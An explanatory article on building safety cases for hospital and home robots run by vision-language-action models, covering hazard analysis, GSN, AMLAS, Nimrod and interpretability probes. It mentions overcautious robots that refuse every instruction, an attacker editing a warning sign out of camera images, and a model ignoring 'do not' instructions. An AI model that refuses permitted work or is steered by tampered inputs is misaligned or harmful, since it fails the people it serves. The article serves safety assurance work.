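# Combining interpretability, behavioural testing and regulation in safety cases for autonomous robots

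## Robots run by learned models and why they need a new kind of safety argument

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and moves without a person steering it. For most of the history of robotics, engineers specified a robot's movements in advance. Some newer robots instead run on a learned model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. The network is trained on recordings of robots at work and on text and images from the web. These robots have cleaned kitchens in homes they had never been in, and companies want to use them in houses, hospitals and warehouses. Before that happens, someone has to show that they are safe enough, usually by writing a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore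 oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, but writing one is harder for a robot whose movements nobody specified.

### Fixed programs, fences and limits

The classic industrial robot is a mechanical arm that welds, paints or packs in a factory. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, a trained worker programs the arm by switching it to manual mode, leading it through the job with a handheld control and storing the result. The worker may have to stand within reach of the arm while teaching it, so in this mode it moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second. In automatic mode the arm repeats the program at working speed, and safety depends on keeping people away from it. Factories use fences, interlocked gates that stop the arm when opened, laser scanners, pressure-sensitive mats, and light curtains that stop the arm when someone breaks a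 beam.

Some industrial robots share their space with workers, so the limits apply to the robot's motion. With speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows as a worker approaches and stops before contact. Power and force limiting allows contact as long as the robot pushes too weakly to injure anyone. Engineers look up the permissible force and pressure for each part of the body in published tables, and must keep the robot away from the face, temples and throat.

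All of this depends on the robot moving predictably, which OSHA says it does if the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. When something changes, people can get hurt. In one accident in OSHA's manual, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the machine was in automatic mode. Cleaning it triggered the signal to resume, and the robot continued along its programmed path and struck the worker. OSHA also cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during installation, programming, testing and maintenance, when people have reason to be inside the fence. After such an accident, an investigator can still read the program to see why the arm moved as it did.

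The rules were also written for a certain kind of workplace. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of the main international standard for industrial robots, covers workplaces that are closed to the public and where everyone present is a working adult. ANSI's *Robotics* (2025), the American National Standards Institute's catalogue entry for the standard, lists uses it does not cover, including healthcare robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. A robot that carries medicines and meals around a hospital ward falls under at least two of these exclusions.

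### From an instruction to a motor command

Roboticists call the learned program that turns sensing and instructions into movement a policy. The most important kind here is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which is built on a model already trained on images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides a VLA into three parts. A visual encoder turns camera images into lists of numbers. A language backbone, the same sort of network that runs a chatbot, combines those numbers with the instruction. An action decoder turns the result into commands for the robot. Developers usually start with a ready-made encoder and backbone, then train the model to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, many of which are recordings of a person operating a robot by remote control.

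$\pi_{0.5}$ ("pi oh five"), built and well documented by the company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), is a learned model that runs a wheeled robot with two arms and four cameras. Suppose a user in a kitchen asks the robot to "put away the dishes". If the user speaks, speech recognition software first turns the request into text. The model takes in this text, the camera images (cut into small patches) and the current position of the robot's joints. It then produces a short text naming a subtask, such as "pick up the plate".

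Next comes the movement. A smaller set of weights inside the same network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a chunk, meaning a short sequence of future movements that suits both the images and the subtask. The chunk consists of target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and target speeds for the wheels, 18 or 19 numbers in all, and the robot receives a new set of them fifty times a second. Simple controllers push each motor towards its target, "without any additional trajectory planning or collision detection", as Black and colleagues put it. In their notation the whole process is

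$$\pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H}, \hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat{\ell})\;\pi_{\theta}(\hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot senses at time $t$, $\ell$ is the user's instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ is the subtask and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the chunk of $H$ movements. The right-hand factor is the probability of a subtask given the instruction, and the factor before it is the probability of the movements given the subtask.

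The movement factor does not include the user's own words, $\ell$. For example, a user might ask the robot to put away the dishes except for the cup with the tablets in it. If the resulting subtask is "pick up the cup", the movement stage has no information about the exception.

The chunks also affect safety. Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, that large VLAs run only a few times a second, while smooth motion takes tens of commands a second. Chunks fill the gap, but they also mean that the robot briefly acts on an old picture. If a child reaches for the plate just after the camera takes that picture, the robot can't respond until the next chunk arrives.

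The model computes the arm's movement when it is needed, so an investigator who wanted to know why the arm moved would have no stored program to inspect. The training data are not a list of what the robot will do either. Black and colleagues used about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from elsewhere, including other robots, laboratory tasks and captioned pictures from the web. That breadth helped the robot to work in three real homes that were absent from its training data, but it also means that nobody can tell from those data how the robot will behave in a fourth.

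Such robots still perform unevenly in unfamiliar places. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports results from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. In September 2026 the company said its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes new to them, on jobs such as folding towels and making beds. A comparison model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. These figures measure competence, not safety, since a robot can leave a bed half-made without hurting anyone, or finish making it but knock over a lamp in the process.

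### Three groups of hazard

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers of robots that take open-ended instructions into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors.

A contextual hazard arises when safety depends on the wider situation as well as on the robot's physical state. The standard example is a robot serving peanuts to patients. Its grip, arm path and force can be the same at every bedside, but the act is still dangerous for a patient with a peanut allergy.

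Misalignment covers behaviour that goes against what the people concerned want, or against society's values, even though the user meant no harm. For example, a robot may correctly plan to pick up a bag of crisps but grip it so hard that it crushes them. The same error would be serious if the robot were holding a patient's wrist.

Adversarial actors are people who misuse or attack the robot. Many of these models are too large to run on the robot, so it sends images to a remote computer, which sends back commands. An attacker with access to that connection could edit a warning sign out of the images, and the robot would drive into the area the sign closes off.

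The groups overlap. Sinha and colleagues also mention a robot that mixes bleach with ammonia after someone tells it to clean the kitchen. They present this as a failure to respect what the user left unsaid, but it could also count as a contextual hazard. For someone writing a safety case, checking all three groups matters more than choosing the exact label.

Within contextual hazards, Sinha and colleagues separate physical from semantic safety, a distinction that probably matters more for the choice of evidence than the grouping of hazards does. Physical safety means staying out of a set $F$ of states in which something collides, falls or presses too hard. If $x(t)$ describes the positions and speeds of the robot and the things around it at time $t$, then $x(t)$ must never enter $F$. Because engineers can write $F$ down, they have been able to spend decades developing methods for avoiding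 it, some with mathematical guarantees.

Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean. A blanket on a chair and a blanket on a space heater differ little in geometry. To put the second into $F$, an engineer would need a description of the world that includes what heaters are for. The engineer would have to do the same for uncut blueberries near a one-year-old and for an endless list of other cases. Semantic and physical safety overlap because a semantic mistake eventually does physical damage, often after a delay, as when the blanket takes time to catch fire.

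Li and colleagues add that such mistakes are more serious in a robot than in a chatbot, because a filter can block a harmful sentence before anyone reads it but can't undo a movement that has already injured someone. Small errors also accumulate over a long task, because each movement changes the scene in which the next one starts.

The older methods are still needed. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, describe robot safety as three concerns that arose in turn, each adding to the ones before: failing components, harmful contact, and bad decisions by a machine in an open world. A robot on a ward still needs a working emergency stop and a limit on how hard it can push, but neither will stop it from putting peanuts on the wrong tray.

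### The safety case and its three layers

The safety case for a fenced robot can be short. The arm can only hurt someone within its reach, the fence keeps everybody out of reach while the arm moves, the interlock stops the arm if anyone opens the gate, and test records show that the interlock works. Engineers have developed notations for setting out claims like these. Almost none of the argument concerns the robot's program. Without the fence, most of the argument no longer holds, and engineers must show how the learned model will behave in rooms and around people it has never encountered.

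Sinha and colleagues conclude that a safety case for such a robot must rely heavily on evaluation, but they note that testing a possibly dangerous robot in the real world is dangerous, slow and expensive. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from simulators, written question sets and a limited number of real trials. No number of trials can cover every situation a robot might meet in a home or a hospital, which is the main reason for drawing on more than one kind of evidence.

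| Layer | Question | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of internals | What inside the model produces the behaviour, and would it still do so in a new situation? | Yes | Only when developers change the model or look into a failure |
| Behavioural tests | What does the robot do when conditions get hard, and how often does it fail? | Yes, in simulation and on real robots | Yes, through programs that watch the robot at work and through repeated tests |
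| Outside oversight | Has someone other than the maker checked the argument, and who can make the maker act when it turns out wrong? | Yes, through assessment and approval | Yes, through incident reports, recalls and control of updates |

Inspection means reading or altering the numbers that the network computes between its input and its output. It belongs in the safety argument because a robot can do the right thing in a test for the wrong internal reasons, a problem that Sinha and colleagues mention. For example, a delivery robot might stop in front of patients only because it has learned to stop at pale hospital gowns. It would pass every trial in which the patients wore those gowns, but could fail with the first patient in a dark dressing gown. An engineer who found the cause could predict that failure. However, Sinha and colleagues call this kind of research on robots "still nascent",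 so for now inspection can support only a small part of the argument.

Tests measure what the robot does, whatever the cause, and they are the only one of the three layers that yields a failure rate. However, they cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. Outside oversight produces little new evidence about the model, but it is useful because a regulator or an independent assessor has less incentive than the maker to find the maker's argument convincing.

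### Why self-driving vehicles supply so much of the evidence

Very few robots of the kind described here have worked among the public for long. Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any robot that makes its own decisions among strangers. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Some of the field's ideas also come from cars. Feng and colleagues credit autonomous vehicles with starting the concern about a machine's own decisions, and Sinha and colleagues take from driving the practice of evaluating a system continuously instead of once before release.

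Roads are unusually orderly, though, with lanes, signs and a layout that a company can map in advance. Because of traffic law, road users know what to expect from each other, and most of the other drivers had to pass a test. The car only has to reach its destination without touching anything, and if a situation is unclear it can usually slow down and stop. Distance driven is a natural measure of exposure, so crashes per million miles is a meaningful safety statistic.

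A kitchen has none of this. People move things every day, and no law governs where they put them. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots for home cleaning, and describes homes as cluttered, unpredictable places where automation has struggled before. A household robot also has to touch things to be useful, so "avoid contact" cannot be the rule. A hospital ward is more regulated, with staff, procedures and fixed rounds, but the people in it are frail, some are confused, and some visitors have never seen the robot before. Stopping is not always safe there either, because a delivery robot that freezes in a doorway may block the team running to a cardiac arrest.

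So a low crash rate for driverless cars in Phoenix is weak evidence about the safety of a hospital robot, even if the cars and the robot run on similar models. The car industry's experience with reporting failures, recalling vehicles and updating a whole fleet at once is much more useful, because makers of hospital robots will face the same problems with fewer precedents of their own.

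## Setting the claims the robot must meet

Engineers start a safety case by writing its claims, because the claims determine what evidence they need. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, point out that a top-level claim such as "The robot is safe" is usually too vague for evidence to support or refute. Engineers therefore specify the operating conditions, list and rate the hazards, turn each hazard into a claim, and split the claims until each one can be tested.

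### An invented hospital robot

Our example is a robot that carries hot drinks and meals from a ward kitchen to patients' beds. The robot, the hospital and all their numbers are invented. A VLA controls the robot's wheels and single arm, and staff and patients can give it spoken instructions. The hospital wants to use it on two general adult wards between 7 am and 8 pm, with a nurse on duty and a lid on every hot drink. Several such robots make a total of 400 deliveries a day.

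Every claim holds only within the robot's operating conditions, so these have to describe the ward as it really is. If they cover only adults but grandchildren visit every afternoon, the robot has to either be safe around children or stay in the kitchen during visiting hours.

The hospital then lists what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the standard definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A cup of tea is a hazard, and tipping it into a patient's lap is a hazardous event. In everyday use, engineers often call both hazards. The hospital lists four hazards in this broader sense: a hot spill on a person, a blow from the arm, food that breaks a patient's dietary restriction, and obedience to an instruction that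 the robot should refuse.

Car makers call the next step hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. They rate each hazardous event by how severe it is, how likely it is, and how well the people involved could still prevent the harm. A spill can badly scald a frail patient, who can't jump out of bed to avoid it. The wrong food is probably rarer, but it can kill someone with a severe allergy, and nobody may notice the mistake until the patient reacts. A visitor can often step back from a moving arm. The fourth hazard has no single rating, because its severity depends on the instruction.

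Before making claims about the model, the hospital should see whether it can remove a hazard altogether, which Feakins and colleagues call the first line of defence. Serving only cold drinks would remove the scalding hazard, but patients want tea, so the hospital can reduce the risk with lids and slightly cooler tea. British regulators expect an operator to keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the expense and effort of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Someone then has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

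In this example, the hospital accepts at most one hot spill on a person per 100,000 deliveries. At 400 deliveries a day, that is at most one every 250 days. Whether this limit is reasonable probably depends on how often the hospital's catering staff spill drinks on patients, which the hospital would have to find out.

| Hazard | Claim | Inspection of internals | Behavioural tests | Outside oversight |
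|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spill on a person | At most one per 100,000 deliveries | Does the model react to a hand near the cup, or only to something that usually appears with it? | Spill rate, including when people reach for the cup | Checks on how the maker counted spills; later, incident reports |
| Blow from the arm | The arm never hits or presses on a person harder than the published limits | Little, if a separate device limits the force | Measured force and stopping distance | Assessment against machinery standards |
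| Food that breaks a dietary restriction | No patient receives food that their current record forbids | Does the record determine the choice, or the look of the tray? | Trials with swapped trays and changed records | Checks that the hospital keeps its records current |
| Obeying an instruction it should refuse | The robot refuses dangerous instructions and follows suitable ones | Does refusal depend on the danger or on certain words? | The same instruction in safe and dangerous situations | Instructions written by testers outside the company |

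Only the first claim contains a rate. The third allows no errors, and no number of successful trials can prove that the robot will never make one. The hospital could set a rate for this claim too, or it could stop relying on the model to meet it. For example, simple software could compare the barcode on the tray with the one on the patient's wristband and block the delivery if they don't match. The claim would then depend mostly on barcodes and records, which are much easier to check than a neural network.

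### Splitting a claim until evidence can bear on it

The spill claim is still too broad to test. Bloomfield and colleagues studied real safety cases and found several standard ways of developing a claim. One is to make its terms precise. "Hot" could mean above 50°C, and "on a person" could include clothing. Another is to divide the claim into parts, here loading the cup, travelling with it and handing it over. Each refinement needs a justification, which they call a side claim. For this division, it is that every spill happens during loading, travel or handover.

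The hospital can divide the target in the same way. Suppose it gives half of the allowance to the handover, which comes to one spill per 200,000 deliveries. Suppose also that patients reach for the cup too early in one delivery out of 50, and that these early reaches cause all the handover spills. The probability of a spill when a patient reaches early must then satisfy

$$P(\text{spill} \mid \text{early reach}) \le \frac{1/200{,}000}{1/50} = \frac{1}{4{,}000}$$

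A test team can work with this number because it can stage early reaches instead of waiting for them to happen. But it also adds an assumption, the one-in-50 figure, which somebody has to check by watching patients on the ward.

Even four hazards soon produce dozens of claims, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. A common way to do so is Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of UK military aircraft had safety cases in this notation. Its current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from a British association of safety engineers. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and a solution is a reference to evidence. Context fixes what the terms mean and where the claim applies, an assumption is a statement that the argument relies on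 without supporting it, and a justification gives the reason for a strategy. In words, part of the hospital's diagram might read:

- Goal 1: The robot spills a hot drink on a person at most once per 100,000 deliveries.
- Context for goal 1: The description of the wards, hours and cups. "Hot" means above 50°C.
- Strategy: Argue separately about loading, travel and handover.
- Justification for the strategy: All recorded spills by catering staff happened during one of these.
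- Goal 2, under the strategy: When a patient reaches early, the robot spills in at most one case in 4,000.
- Assumption for goal 2: Patients reach early in at most one delivery in 50.
- Solution for goal 2: The report on the handover trials.

The goals for loading and travel have no evidence yet. GSN has a mark for such undeveloped goals, so a reader can see the gap. Diagrams can also hide gaps. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety argument for an AI model because it gives no reasoning to connect the evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The hospital's solution, the trial report, has a similar weakness. It supports goal 2 only if people in the trial reached for cups the way patients do, and the diagram contains no argument for that.

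### AMLAS, stage by stage

GSN is only a notation, so it doesn't specify what evidence a safety case for a neural network needs. The best-known method for deciding this is probably AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York in England. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages and supply a GSN template for each, with blanks for the details of the system. Their example is a network that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

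In the first stage, the team sets the scope by asking how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and how many signs the car will pass in that distance. Dividing the first number by the second gives the acceptable chance of missing a single sign, much as the hospital arrived at one in 4,000. After allowing for braking distance and the number of camera frames the car needs, Paterson and colleagues require the network to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the network must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

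A 95% detection requirement can be enough for a safety system because the car sees each sign in many frames and doesn't need to detect it in all of them. This only works if the misses are scattered. If a branch covers half of a sign, the network may miss that sign in every frame, which would barely lower the average over all signs.

In the second stage, the team translates these three requirements into a single machine learning score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors. The score must be at least 0.90. Because a single score can hide a bad result on one of the three, the team must also show that reaching 0.90 satisfies each original requirement. The score must also hold up in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

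The third stage concerns data, which take the place of a written specification. Paterson and colleagues ask whether the data are relevant to the place of use, complete, accurate and balanced. In their example, the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. The team also adds artificial pictures of heavy rain because the data contain too few.

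Training comes fourth. The developers produce many candidate models and log their choices and reasons. If several candidates meet the requirements, the team picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms.

In the fifth stage, verification, the team tests the chosen model on data that its developers have never seen. The data should contain many difficult but realistic cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk, and don't need to be balanced. The team can also increase the fog until the model fails, then check whether the real roads ever get that foggy. For some networks, the team can prove mathematically that small changes to an image won't change the output, but such proofs don't yet scale to many of the large networks that industry uses.

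The sixth stage covers deployment. The car's computer may need a compressed version of the model with less precise weights, so the team repeats the tests on that hardware. Monitoring then continues for as long as the system is in use. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer in which clinical use revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design. Its developers had to return to the hazard analysis, which provides input to the first stage.

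Researchers have applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system, a wildfire alarm and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. It suits the hospital robot less well, because Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples to recognise or predict something, and they exclude large language models from their main focus. A stop-sign detector has one task and a correct answer for every picture, but a robot can put down a cup in many acceptable ways. The data stage is also much harder when most of the training data come from other robots and the web, as they did for $\pi_{0.5}$. The hospital can still follow the stages in order, but most of its requirements will have to describe what the robot does rather than what a component recognises.

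AMLAS also covers only the learned component. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places it within a larger structure of four linked arguments. One is about balancing safety against other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. Another covers the whole system, including its backups and the people who supervise it. The other two cover a model trained for a particular purpose, which is where AMLAS belongs, and a general-purpose model. A VLA needs both of these last two because its makers train a general model for a particular job. For the hospital, this means that a fault in the tray barcodes and undesirable behaviour in the language backbone belong in the same safety case.

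### Instructions to refuse and instructions to follow

The fourth hazard on the hospital's list hardly exists for a stop-sign detector, because nobody talks to it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose RAISE, a method for addressing this hazard. They try it on SimLingo, a VLA that drives a simulated car and accepts instructions in ordinary language.

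Yu and colleagues begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They list five system functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they work out what happens if a function fails, rate the result, and write a safety goal for the most serious cases. They judge an instruction together with the situation because "reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but could kill a pedestrian behind the car.

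An ordinary HARA covers only hazards. Yu and colleagues add "safe events", which describe the outcome when the car follows a safe instruction in each situation. This gives them two reusable GSN patterns. The "reject instruction" pattern supports the claim that the system refuses dangerous instructions, and the "accept adequate instructions" pattern supports the claim that it follows safe ones. Both split the claim by driving situation until the analyst can attach evidence.

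The second pattern rules out a robot that meets the first claim by refusing everything. Such a robot would be useless, and on a ward it could also be dangerous, for example if it refused to clear a doorway in an emergency. Yu and colleagues leave safe events out of the risk rating because they treat them as harmless, but the hospital should rate wrong refusals in the same way as wrong obedience.

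The top goal of the SimLingo safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe to use, but its context is the CARLA driving simulator, where other cars and pedestrians behave randomly. Even a complete argument would therefore support only a claim about a simulated car. Extending that claim to a real street would require showing that the simulator resembles the street in the ways that matter for each instruction. RAISE also only organises evidence from the system's existing documents and does not produce new evidence. Yu and colleagues have yet to extend the patterns to ambiguous or malicious instructions. Ambiguous instructions would be common in a hospital. For example, "Give him his tea" may be fine until the patient is scheduled for surgery and has to stop drinking.

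### The objection that authors find what they look for

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*).

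Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, told nuclear engineers in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the safety case had left 40% of the risks open or badly handled, including the fatal one. The air force had left the work to the manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base took no part, and very few of them knew the document existed. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave described military safety cases in general as "self-fulfilling prophesies", whose writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why it might not be.

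Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this objection for years. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she identifies: people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to ignore the rest. Another is after-the-fact assurance, where the argument comes too late to influence the design. The hospital robot's maker could easily make both mistakes. It could report thousands of deliveries without a spill and never ask why nobody in the trials had a tremor. If someone did ask after the arm was finished, the easiest response would be to add a paragraph arguing that tremors don't matter.

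Supporters of safety cases concede part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of it. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted to rename them "risk cases", but according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. A new name would probably have done little to prevent the Nimrod accident, because the aircraft's safety case already listed the fatal risk but left it open.

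### Defeaters, confidence and outside challenge

A more practical reply is to make authors write down the objections to their own safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues do this with defeaters, which come in two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false. If the hospital robot spilled two drinks on people in 5,000 test deliveries, that is 40 times the target rate, and the maker has to fix the robot or withdraw the claim. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing whether it is true. For example, the hospital divided the spill claim into loading, travel and handover because its catering staff had never spilled a drink at any other time. But patients may help themselves to drinks from a passing robot, as they might from a trolley, while few would take one from a tray a person was carrying.

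The maker records each defeater next to the claim it attacks, with the answer or a note that there isn't one yet. The 2021 edition of GSN added symbols for such challenges. In a machine-readable version of GSN from the German research institute fortiss, a defeater can attack any part of the argument, including the context and the assumptions. This matters here because the trolley problem concerns a justification, while the visiting grandchildren are a matter of context. Recording defeaters doesn't remove the bias, since an author can still list only the objections that are easy to answer. Bloomfield and colleagues took their own templates to two workshops, where outside specialists looked for defeaters.

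Authors can also state how confident they are in each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) first check that the argument is logically sound, then express confidence in the evidence as probabilities and use these to calculate confidence in the top claim. Such numbers look more reliable than they are. A NASA report found little evidence that any proposed technique for calculating confidence gives trustworthy results, and Bloomfield and colleagues call the subject a research topic. For now, the hospital would learn more from a sentence such as "we doubt this figure because all the volunteers were under 40" than from a confidence of 93%.

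Independent challenge probably helps most, because it doesn't depend on the author's willingness to look for faults. Haddon-Cave cites a list of traps by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, who observed that a safety case needs one person skilled at writing it and another skilled at attacking it, and that the second is often missing. The challenger has to examine the argument itself. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process instead, and an earlier inquiry into a British rail disaster heard the same complaint. The inspectors' guide at ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, now has an appendix on the Nimrod failings. The hospital's challengers should include nurses and kitchen staff, since they know which patients grab at cups.

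None of this proves that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that there is no robust evidence that safety cases are effective, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. Nor has anyone shown that a safety case with recorded defeaters leads to fewer accidents than one without. The argument for recording defeaters is based on the failures they are designed to prevent, which are well documented.

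Work published in 2026 has extended the dispute to AI. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argues that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that developers should simply collect evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, from the first design decision until the system is retired. But they think many proposed safety cases for advanced AI deserve the criticism, because these rest on the developer having found nothing wrong at the time of release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, in which testing is only one step.

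A robot maker may be unable to meet that standard if it builds on another company's model, because it took no part in many of the decisions that shaped the model. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add that developers discover what such models can do only after training, and that an outside supplier can change a model in ways the user doesn't control. The hospital's safety case should therefore name the exact version of the model and lapse when the version changes. Lee and colleagues also list evidence about a model's internal mechanisms as one type, alongside tests and field data, and other researchers have begun to write argument patterns for using it.

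The newest worry is that nobody involved may understand the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI can now write documents that look coherent even though no person has grasped the argument. They want whoever approves a system to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The hospital manager, for example, might have to predict how changing cup suppliers would affect the spill rate. Barrett and colleagues applied their method to an invented company whose robots work alongside people and devised such tests for its decision-makers, but they haven't yet tried the tests on anyone.

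## Examining the model's internal workings before deployment

The hospital's list of hazards comes with questions about the inside of the model, such as whether the robot reacts to a hand near the cup or only to another cue that usually appears with it. Trials may not settle this, because the robot will hold the cup still in either case as long as the hand and the other cue appear together. Engineers can investigate by reading the numbers inside the network, called activations, or by changing them and watching what the robot does. Most of these methods come from research on language models, and researchers began using them on large robot models only around 2025.

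Examining a model before deployment requires access to its internal workings. A hospital that buys a robot usually won't have that access, so the maker has to do the examination or open the model to an outside assessor.

### Linear probes

Models like $\pi_{0.5}$ work through their input in layers. They divide it into tokens, such as a patch of an image, a piece of the instruction or one movement in the coming chunk, and every layer computes a list of numbers $h$ for each token. A linear probe is a small formula that tries to read one fact from that list:

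$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

To probe for a hand near the cup, an engineer records the activations during many handovers and labels each moment by whether a hand was there. The engineer then chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat{y}$ matches the labels as well as possible. If the probe is also right about new handovers, the layer contains the information in a simple form.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave five VLAs several kinds of instruction, including the correct one, an empty one and one not to do the task. Probes on the late layers distinguished the kinds more than 99% of the time in every model. Yet when $\pi_{0.5}$ was instructed not to do a task, the robot did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. The difference between "do" and "do not" was present in the network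 but hardly affected the arm. A successful probe is therefore very weak evidence that the hospital robot will obey "don't give him tea".

A probe can also pick up the wrong fact. If patients nearly always lean forward when they reach, a probe for "hand near the cup" may detect leaning instead. To check, the engineer needs recordings of people who lean without reaching and of people who reach without leaning.

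Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe has found by removing that information from the activations. Grant and colleagues did this with probes that predicted the arm's movements, and the robot then failed its tasks, which showed that the network depended on that information.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what an engineer thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder searches the activations without labels. It is useful because a single number in $h$ rarely has a clear meaning. The network represents more things than it has numbers, so each number mixes several of them, which researchers call superposition. The autoencoder rewrites $h$ as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

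$$h \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

Each direction $u_i$ is a feature, and $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly it is active. Training keeps the sum close to $h$ while allowing only a few features to be active at once. An engineer can look at the moments when a feature is most active and name it accordingly, such as "gripper above the object".

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine the internal workings of $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA, an open-source model. They could interpret 95 of the 120 features they sampled, but an interpretable feature isn't necessarily general. Some features became active whenever the robot gripped something, in many different scenes. Most were active only in a particular scene or recording, and Swann and colleagues call these memorised.

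To estimate how common memorised features were, Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand and trained a simple classifier on measures such as the share of recordings in which a feature appears. The classifier counted 97% of features as memorised in a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that had received extra training on LIBERO, a common benchmark of simulated household tasks. The share was 89% after training on DROID, a larger and more varied collection of robot recordings, and over 99% for OpenVLA. The exact percentages deserve little trust because they rest on only 30 labelled examples. The researchers put more weight on the pattern that more varied training data went with more general features.

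Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, dispute Swann and colleagues' finding about memorisation. They attribute it to the method, which averaged the activations of all tokens before training the autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues kept the tokens separate. They named a feature only if the named event was happening at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and checked this again on new recordings. Many names passed, including on a task that the autoencoder had not been trained on. This shows that general features exist, but it doesn't show what share of features are memorised.

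The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. When Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders on OpenVLA from different random starting points, the two shared 81 to 83% of their named features. An engineer who builds an argument on one feature should check that it also appears in a second training run.

A more serious problem is that a reconstruction can look accurate but lose information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues replaced activations in $\pi_{0.5}$ with an autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot worked on simulated tasks. In one version, they first averaged the activations over the 50 movements in a chunk. The reconstruction explained more than 95% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% because averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. When they reconstructed each movement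 separately, the success rate was 81.3%.

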